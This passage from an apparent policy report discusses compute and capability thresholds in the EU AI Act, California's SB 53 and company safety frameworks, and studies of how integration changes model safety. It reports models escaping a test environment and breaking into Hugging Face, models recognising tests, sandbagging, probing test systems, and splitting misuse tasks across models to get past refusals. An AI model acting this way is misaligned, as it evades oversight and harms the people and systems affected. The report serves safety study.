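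The line is only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is as capable or as influential as the large ones. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
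- results on capability tests, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use;
- the model's reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it;
- the number of registered end users.

The last two criteria roughly measure n, the number of exposed systems in the sum for total risk. CVSS has no equivalent criteria. But they count users regardless of what they use the model for. The presumption therefore covers a model that ten thousand small shops use to write advertisements, but not one that only five hospitals use to set drug doses.

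### California's higher line

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, applies to "frontier models", which the National Law Review describes as foundation models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which means the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

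These developers must review the framework every year and regularly send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* adds that the limit is 24 hours if people are in imminent danger and that penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

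Unlike the European Commission, California officials cannot designate a smaller model. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators excluded foundation models below the compute line. They also replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers with yearly recommendations from the state's technology department. The same amendments exempted risks from information that a model repeats in much the same form as a public source, a simple test of marginal risk. The law firm ZwillGen notes that legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller systems may pose risks in future.

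### Capable models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of what AI can do.

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original run. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, this doesn't put the Claude models over the threshold, because Anthropic's figure also includes later training. A commenter there points out that the word "most" means the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still be above it.

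A company becomes a frontier developer if even one of its models is above the threshold. But it must report incidents only for its frontier models, so the law can apply to a company without covering most of its products.

Better training methods make any fixed compute threshold less useful each year. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in the third year. By then, an equally dangerous model would fall below the European threshold as well.

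In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. California officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blames the law's compute threshold for this, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

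McCandlish says that Anthropic called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point when it supported the bill, and that since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently, though he admits that the company cannot see its competitors' figures.

Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends on the duties it triggers. At present a California developer mostly has to publish and report, so including a harmless model adds little burden. In November the state's advisers proposed adding standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and power to order a shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). If those duties depended on the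 same threshold, wrongly including a model would burden its developer far more.

### What compute cannot show

Another way to rate a model early is to measure its pretraining loss, which is how badly it predicts unseen text before later training. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, which reflects improvements in training methods that compute does not. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

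But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan gives as a drawback of using loss as a limit. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a worse capability score, 137 against 149. Anthropic ran these tests with differing settings, so small gaps mean little, but the settings can't easily explain why GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower despite its better loss.

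Neither number changes when someone builds the model into a product. An integrator who lets a model run programs and search the web may make it much more useful to an attacker without training it further. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model with 200 billion parameters, that threshold would be 4 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

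A compute threshold also misses small specialised models. Biological design tools generally need much less compute than a leading language model, yet the RAND Europe index put several of them in its highest risk group.

These are good reasons not to rely on compute alone. But tests of ability can't replace it, because a developer can calculate compute before training starts. Regulators can then tell which developers to question while there is still time to change the plan. They have to trust the developer's figure, though, because companies usually keep their training compute secret. IT之家 reports that McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's.

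### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

The largest developers also test what their models can do. Each publishes a framework that names dangerous abilities, sets capability thresholds and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that can help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

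In one test for this threshold, novices carry out a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without. Suppose 5 of 20 novices succeed with the model and 2 of 20 without it. The success rate rises from 10% to 25%, but a gap at least this large in the model's favour would occur by chance about one time in five even if the model made no difference. A trial with 200 people in each group would settle the question, but it would cost far more and might take longer than the company is willing to delay a release.

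Companies revise their frameworks often. The table describes three versions from 2025; Anthropic has rewritten its policy since then.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main domains | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; models that evade human control |
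| A weapons threshold | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| What reaching it triggers | Stronger barriers to misuse and to theft of the weights | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release | A reviewed argument that release is safe, and security suited to the threshold |

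The companies' policies cover different risk domains, even though their products are similar. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had thresholds for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's policy listed them as a risk to watch. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the April version of its policy, and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own five months later.

Even the two novice thresholds differ. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, so its threshold does not change as other companies release better models. Anthropic's wording sets no such date. A model whose answers are already available from a competitor could therefore count as providing significant help under OpenAI's policy but not under Anthropic's.

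### What the company tests assume

All three companies try to estimate what a determined person could get out of the model, so they don't test the version an ordinary customer would use. The Anthropic policy calls for tests on models without the safety training that might hide an ability. OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses requests. Both companies assume that somebody will get past the safeguards.

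Testers also give the model tools. Google DeepMind adds software that lets a model work in steps, so that its tests cover systems people are likely to build with the model. OpenAI uses the best such software available at the time. Testers have to guess what integrators will build, just as an analyst who scores a library has to imagine a program around it. Better software may also appear a month after release.

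Developers differ more in how they handle fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy requires at least some training to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. An attacker with the weights could fine-tune the model much further. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a copy to be good at biology and hacking, and concluded that even this copy stayed below its "high" threshold. A company that serves a model only from its own computers has less reason to run such a test, because it controls who can fine-tune the model.

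The thresholds include guesses about who would misuse the model, such as "novices" or "people with low to medium resources". A tool that adds little for a state weapons programme may greatly help an undergraduate, and the reverse is also possible.

The frameworks first rate something close to the bare model. Each company then rates the deployed product, judging its safeguards separately and deciding whether to release it. FIRST's rule for software libraries has the same two steps, but integrators are responsible for the second and often skip it. An AI developer that runs its own service can do both, since it chooses the filters and can see who is using the service. Once it publishes the weights, only the first rating still applies to every copy.

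OpenAI's framework requires the company to reassess a model when a significant change in how it offers the model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, makes the earlier assessment unreliable. The framework places no such duty on an integrator who connects the model to a bank's payment system.

### Models that recognise a test

Capability thresholds work only if tests detect the relevant abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned in 2025 that capability tests were not on track to do what these policies require of them.

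A low tier deserves less confidence than a high one, because passing a test is direct evidence that a model has an ability, while failing may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers didn't draw it out, or that the model held back. A worst-case software score has the opposite problem. Developers can leave a safety margin by adding safeguards before a model clearly reaches the threshold. Bengio and colleagues found that several companies did something like this in 2025, adding safeguards because tests could not rule out that their models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

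### Integration in the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to examine four dangers for each of these models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

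A signatory must define risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier its model has not yet reached. It must also explain why the risk at each tier is acceptable, or what safeguards would make it so, and allow a margin for error.

The chapter addresses integration at several points. Under its principles, signatories should consider the software around a model, the architecture of the whole system and the computing power available when it runs. Tests should use tools and supporting software that match how people will probably use the model. Signatories choose these based on their own planned products and how others use similar models. The chapter also lists release strategy, human oversight and the number of users among the factors that can raise or lower the risk.

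Signatories must keep monitoring their models after release, including in their own products. Monitoring a model in a product provides evidence that pre-release tests cannot, such as attempts at misuse that the testers had not thought of.

The approach works best for uses that resemble existing ones. A developer can test a coding assistant before release because it has seen many others, but it cannot test the internal system of a power company that has not yet bought access. If users download the model, the developer may receive no information about how they use it.

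*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) sensibly suggests that each organisation take on the assessments for which it has much better information or abilities than others in the chain. The model's developer would look for dangerous abilities and for failures that could affect many products at once, and the power company would examine what its own system can switch off. The Code can require the developer's assessments, but the power company's duties come from other law, including the Act's rules for high-risk uses.

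### One model sold as two products

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

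Any rating of the model without its safeguards is the same for both products, because they took the same training compute and a test that removes the safeguards should find the same abilities. The probability of harm differs because Anthropic relies on filters for one product and on checking its customers for the other.

A product with fewer safeguards can be misused by fewer people if access to it is restricted, even though each user can do more with it. Suppose that Fable has 10 million users, of whom 100 want help with a cyberattack, and its safeguards stop all but five of them. Suppose also that Mythos has 2,000 approved users, including one attacker whom the checks missed. No safeguard stops that attacker, so one person misuses Mythos while five misuse Fable. If the checks had missed ten attackers, more people would have misused Mythos than Fable.

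A single rating for the model would force Anthropic to either block legitimate security researchers or give strangers the same access. Rating each product avoids this, but only while Anthropic controls the weights. A thief who copied the weights would bypass the customer checks and any filter that runs outside the model. Security against theft therefore has to match what the model can do without these safeguards, even if most customers use only the restricted version.

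### A change that travels with the weights

The Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could not check who downloaded them or keep a filter running on other people's computers. Instead, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

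This changes the component itself, so even integrators who never read a safety notice receive the weaker version. A software maintainer does much the same by deleting a dangerous function from a library instead of warning people not to call it.

The change looks modest next to the model's overall progress. The score rose by 48 points from one model to the next, and would have risen by 57.5 without the removal, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain. But the new model also fails 19% of the tasks, twice the 9.5% it would otherwise fail. Those extra failures could matter a good deal if they are the hardest steps in a real attack, though an attacker might hardly notice them if they are scattered among minor tasks.

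Undoing the removal is also easier than adding the missing function to a library would be. Someone with the weights can train the model on the material that Moonshot took out, or give it access to a collection of hacking manuals. The money and skill this takes would be a better measure of the protection than the drop in the score. Training compute can't measure the protection, because leaving a small amount of text out of the training data barely changes the number of operations.

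### The case for deciding in advance

A company can apply risk tiers before anyone is hurt, which is a major advantage over methods that first need information from deployers. The weights of a model like Kimi can't be recalled once they are published, so the last chance to act is before release.

Assigning a model to a risk tier doesn't require a list of its uses. If a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer needs safeguards against that even if 99.9% of customers want help with spreadsheets. This argument is strongest for very large harms that need few special circumstances. It is much weaker for harm from bad medical advice, which depends almost entirely on who is asking and whether a doctor checks the answer.

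Safeguards that developers build into a model can also protect systems whose integrators lack the money and knowledge to assess it. A small company that builds a homework helper cannot test whether the underlying model would help someone make nerve agents. For this kind of danger, it makes sense to put the burden on the model's developer.

### How the company frameworks scored

Whether tiers deliver these benefits depends on the documents that define them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, it provides quotations from the framework and the reasoning behind the score.

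Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice for each criterion found among the twelve companies.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
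| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance has the most room for quick improvement, because companies could copy practices that others already have. For example, seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. The row on thresholds is more worrying for anyone who relies on tiers. A company that copied all its competitors' best ideas would still score only 39% on thresholds, so much of the necessary work hasn't yet been done at any of the companies.

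The weakest point is the link between a threshold and an amount of harm. A well-founded threshold starts with a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm that the company will accept. The company then models how a given ability could lead to that harm. From this it derives a rule that if the model reaches a measurable level of ability, the safeguards must reach a measurable level of effectiveness. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving anything an outsider could measure.

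Each AI company sets its own risk criteria and judges its own models against them, so nobody can tell whether two companies' thresholds allow similar amounts of risk. CVSS users often disagree about scores, but they are at least answering the same eight questions.

Most of the companies also scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. A tier can reflect only the dangers on a company's list. Horsepox exposed the same weakness in the list of 15 microbes.

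Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure whether a written commitment exists, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it, and that some of the scoring is subjective. A company might also do careful work that it hasn't described in public. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, led the earlier study that supplied the standard. Nuclear operators had decades of accidents and near misses to learn from, so scoring 34% against that standard is less bad for an AI company than it would be for a nuclear power station. Even so, the median of 18% is low enough that revising a few disputed scores would still leave the overall results poor.

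### Promises that a company can change

Stelling and colleagues found that companies often say they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, without saying who would decide. Several companies also judge their own risk relative to their competitors'. OpenAI's framework, for instance, lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. This is understandable because one company's restraint prevents little harm if people can get the same help from another company. But if every company reasons this way, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

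Some commitments have weakened from one version to the next without a clear explanation. Anthropic, which had the best score in the study, did explain its largest change, made within months of the study. The third version of its policy, from February 2026, dropped its central promise to halt training whenever the matching safeguards were not ready. The policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

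SB 53 gives these documents legal force: a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework. This may discourage precise promises, because a prosecutor can check a promise to hold back any model that passes a stated test score much more easily than a promise to take "appropriate" measures. Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

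Supporters of the law can reasonably answer that it is meant to gather evidence for later rules while companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own methods. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes its purpose this way. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. California's November proposals would instead have the state set the baseline and independent testers check the results. Common thresholds would at least let regulators and integrators compare models. Someone would still have to decide how much harm each threshold permits, which none of the twelve companies has done well.

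## How much integration changes what an AI model can do

A capability threshold applies to the model its developer tested, but most people use a model inside a product. The integrator who built the product may have given the model tools, documents, extra computing time, further training or other models to work with. If these changes made little difference to the harm, a careful rating of the model would cover nearly every product that contains it.

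### A request with the harmful part left out

Computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that looking at a model cannot settle most questions about safety. Their main example is phishing, the sending of emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. A typical phishing email mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open a document. Nothing in that text is malicious. The harm is in the document, which a fraudster has no reason to show the model when asking it to write the email.

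The argument has four steps:

1. Whether an output does harm depends on what somebody does with it.
2. A person who means harm can keep that information from the model.
3. The model then receives the same request from honest and dishonest people, so it has to help both or refuse both.
4. Safety training cannot separate the two groups, so most defences have to be somewhere else, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

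Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of an attacker's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. For disinformation, an adversary can ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit the argument mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents or bias. They make an exception for content that is wrong however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person shown has agreed. Many developers make their models refuse to produce any intimate images anyway. They consider this tradeoff worthwhile, whereas refusing to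 write any emails would be hard to justify.

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about law and AI, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), accepting a number of their points but not the sweeping conclusion. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, so someone has to work out which is best for each danger.

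A simple rule helps with this. A developer should make a model refuse a type of request if:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

Here p is the share of requests that come from people who intend harm, H is the expected harm from helping one of them, and B is the benefit of helping an honest user. Suppose one email request in 10,000 comes from a fraudster, the model's help adds $1,000 to the victims' expected losses, and an honest user gains $1. The expected harm per request, pH, is 10 cents and the expected benefit, (1 − p)B, is almost $1, so refusing would do more harm than good.

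Suppose that one in 10,000 requests for detailed help with a nerve agent comes from someone who would use it, and that the help adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack costing $10 billion. Then H is $10 million and the left side is $1,000. Very few chemists would gain that much from an answer, so the model should refuse. The model has as little information about the sender here as it did with the email. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the email, but O'Keefe is right about the nerve agent because the possible harm is so large that the sender's identity hardly matters.

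H should include only marginal risk. OpenAI studied this for its gpt-oss models in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). It deliberately trained a copy for dangerous tasks, and the copy improved most in biology but on average remained below OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI concluded that the release might add some biological risk without significantly advancing what the best models could do. The comparison with o3 is only partly reassuring, because o3 ran behind OpenAI's safeguards and the gpt-oss weights do not.

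*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes upstream from downstream safety. Upstream safety covers dangers that don't depend on a particular application, such as a model explaining how to make bombs. Downstream safety concerns a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather.

### An office assistant with and without instructions

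Researchers measure how much a product changes a model's behaviour by testing the same model with and without a particular addition. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as office assistants in realistic copies of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, documents and file storage. Of the 44 tasks, 20 were ordinary office work and 24 gave the model an opportunity to do harm, for example by sending confidential figures outside the company or deleting protected emails.

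The researchers ran each task five times in each set-up. The plain set-up had only OpenClaw, a program that carries out the model's commands. The full set-up added documentation for the office services and a page of instructions, half of which were safety rules.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, plain → full | Unsafe actions, plain → full | Risky tasks completed safely, plain → full |
|---|---|---|---|
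| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% → 63% | 0% → 23% | 0% → 50% |
| GLM-5 | 3% → 60% | 0% → 23% | 1% → 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% → 58% | 4% → 10% | 2% → 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% → 56% | 0% → 13% | 1% → 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% → 53% | 0% → 7% | 0% → 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% → 39% | 0% → 23% | 0% → 26% |

In the plain set-up, five of the six models took no unsafe actions, but they also did almost no work. They invented commands, and between 39% and 65% of the runs ended within three steps. With the additions, the models could do the work, but they could also cause harm.

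The test probably overstates the change. Few integrators would sell a product as limited as the plain set-up, and the researchers refined their additions on the same tasks they used for the test. They also designed the risky tasks to provoke violations, so the rate in real offices may be far below 23%. The table doesn't reliably rank the models by safety either, because the 95% confidence intervals for unsafe actions overlap, running from 8% to 40% for Opus and from 0% to 15% for GPT-5.4.

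In some set-ups, Li and colleagues also tested the documentation with and without the instructions. Adding the instructions, with their safety rules, lowered Flash-Lite's rate of unsafe actions from 48% to 33% in Gemini CLI, Google's own program, but raised it from 18% to 23% in OpenClaw. The rule to ignore planted instructions backfired with Claude Sonnet. A legal document barred staff from amending contracts until the client had been notified, but Claude Sonnet classified this as a planted instruction and changed all five contracts.

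The program around the model also affected how often it probed the system running the test. GPT-5.4 did this 1,471 times in OpenAI's Codex and 25 times in OpenClaw. Sonnet, by contrast, did it 377 times in OpenClaw and never in Anthropic's Claude Code.

Removing a tool may limit a model less than an integrator expects. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), researchers took away some of the programming tools that models used in hacking exercises. Performance fell only slightly because the models generally found simple ways to do the same things with their remaining tools, though they needed more steps and made more errors.

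### When the product changes the question

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested a smaller change, the addition of scaffolding. Scaffolding is software that organises a model's work, for instance by calling the model several times. Gringras gave six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers for bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user's opinions, and correct decisions about when to refuse.

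| Set-up | How it works | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers once | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model can reason and use simple tools in a loop | 75.1% |
| Critic | The same model, with different instructions, checks the answer | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question, answers the parts separately and combines them | 68.6% |

Two scaffolds left the average score almost unchanged, and the third lowered it by 7.3 percentage points. The critic scaffold improved truthfulness from 83.5% to 87.6% and slightly reduced flattery, but these gains are not visible in the average.

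Part of the loss from map-reduce may come from the test itself. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. The model then answered an open question, and a later step had to match that answer to one of the options. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave models the same questions with and without the options. On the flattery test, they gave a good answer 33.7% of the time with options and 53.3% without. The two forms needed different scoring methods, so this gap doesn't measure a change in the models' behaviour, but it does show that a safety score can change by almost 20 points without the model becoming safer.

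The averages also hide opposite effects on different models. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on the flattery test and Meta's Llama 4 gained 18.8. The scaffold's average effect on this test was close to zero, so an integrator who knew only the average would misjudge its effect on both models.

Gringras tested Opus 4.6 and also used it to build most of the test software, which could have favoured that model. Without Opus, the map-reduce result still holds, with a loss of 5.6 points. But none of the scaffolds gave the model access to anything outside the conversation. Comparing these results with the office experiment suggests that reorganising a model's work matters less than extending what it can access.

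### More time to work

A model can often do more if it has longer to work. Testers limit how long it works with a token budget, the amount of text it may process before it has to stop. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the budget for six models on five tests. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit many answers per attempt.

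| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Command-line tasks (TerminalBench) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

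The two results of 0.3 mean different things. The budget for software repair nearly doubled, so the small gain is weak evidence of what a much larger budget might achieve. The medical budget grew more than 600-fold, but the models had already reached their limit within the usual budget.

The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems, and gains varied widely between models. The scoring was generous, because a task counted as solved if any of the model's answers was correct. On the expert questions, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when it was not.

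Someone trying to break into a computer can tell whether an attempt worked. McFadyen and colleagues also tested ten models on 71 hacking exercises that gave this kind of feedback. All ten were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit. On its own set of narrow hacking tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. A safety test with a smaller budget would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

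Defenders may benefit less than attackers from spending more on computation. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), models solved more tasks on a test of attacking skills when researchers raised the spending limit. On a test of investigating attacks, the highest-scoring model cost less to run than some of the others. An investigator has to find the right evidence, and more computation may not lead to it.

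Newer models make better use of large computation budgets, so a developer who tests with the same budget every year will underestimate each generation by more than the last. A customer or an attacker can also buy more computation after release without changing the model.

### Documents to consult

Companies often connect a model to a collection of documents so that it can look up facts, which is called retrieval. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether relying on a trustworthy collection makes a model safer. They asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia.

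Eight of the models gave far more unsafe answers. The rate for Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. The harmful information seldom came from Wikipedia, since 94.7% of the sets of paragraphs contained no harmful answer. Llama's rate was still 7.9% with those harmless sets alone. An and colleagues suspect that summarising sources does not resemble the situations in which models learn to refuse.

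Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, staying below 1% with harmless paragraphs. Attacks designed to defeat the bare models' safeguards also worked less well once the paragraphs were present.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, isolated the influence of the documents more carefully. They asked five newer open-weight models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random documents. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly, so lower is better.

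| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

A document with the answer raised the rate by 31 to 67 points. Documents on the same topic lowered it for three models and raised it slightly for two. Random documents lowered it for all five, but a model may decline because it cannot find the answer in the documents, and may be just as willing to help as before. Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that declining for this reason should not count as safety.

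A correct answer to a harmful question is not always dangerous, so the researchers also had three other AI models judge the responses. The judges agreed that responses were most dangerous when the models had documents containing the answer. They ranked Qwen third safest of the five models without documents, but least safe with the answer available. A company that chose Qwen based on its ranking without documents could end up with the least safe of the five products.

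The two studies reached different results on harmless documents, perhaps because they used different models and judges. Both found that a document containing dangerous information makes a harmful answer much more likely. An integrator can check the document collection for such information, but the model's developer has never seen the collection.

### Training for an innocent purpose

Integrators can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples from their own field. This can weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even if none of the examples is harmful. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, and separately on general instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model better at the new task but substantially worse at refusing harmful requests. A method designed to preserve refusals kept the refusal rate high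 but slightly reduced performance.

Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they were built from. The UltraMedical family was consistently safer than its general counterparts, three other medical families were less safe, and in another the effect depended on the model's size. Overall, medical training brought no significant safety benefit, so a hospital cannot assume that a medical model is safer.

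It is hard to predict how much fine-tuning will weaken a model's safeguards. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that safety scores varied surprisingly after trivial changes to the training set-up. Two integrators who start from the same model and follow nearly the same procedure could therefore get different results, so a test of one fine-tuned copy is weak evidence about another. Fraser and colleagues also think that most well-meaning developers who fine-tune a model don't know they may be weakening its safeguards.

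### Several models together

Models can be more dangerous in combination, as software flaws can. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an early experiment that divided a misuse task between a capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker model that refused less often. In the pairing with the largest gain, each model alone succeeded at most about 3% of the time, while the two together succeeded 43% of the time. The capable model handled only requests that were harmless on their own, so its safeguards never failed. These models are now old and another AI model judged the results, but judging errors could not easily explain such a large gap.

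That experiment needed a human adversary to divide the task. In many current products, one model routinely splits up a job and passes the parts to other models. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 fully carried out 30.6% of a set of hazardous tasks when it worked alone and 77.6% under this arrangement. GPT-5's rate rose from 22.5% alone to 61.2% when a more permissive model delegated the work to it.

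Teams of models can also behave worse on ordinary business tasks. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of models with single models on 12 tasks for a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company. The teams were better at reaching business goals but worse at following ethical rules. Members worked on narrow parts of the problem and overlooked the rules for the whole, and members that behaved well failed to correct the others.

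This is the missing context that Narayanan and Kapoor described, but here the members lack it because the work is divided among them, not because a fraudster is hiding it. If that is the cause, restoring the context should help. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports experiments suggesting that teams can behave as well as a single model if their members know the safety goals for the whole system and have the authority to pursue them. The critic in Gringras's experiment also saw the whole answer, which may be why adding a second role did so little damage there.

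### A robot and a break-in

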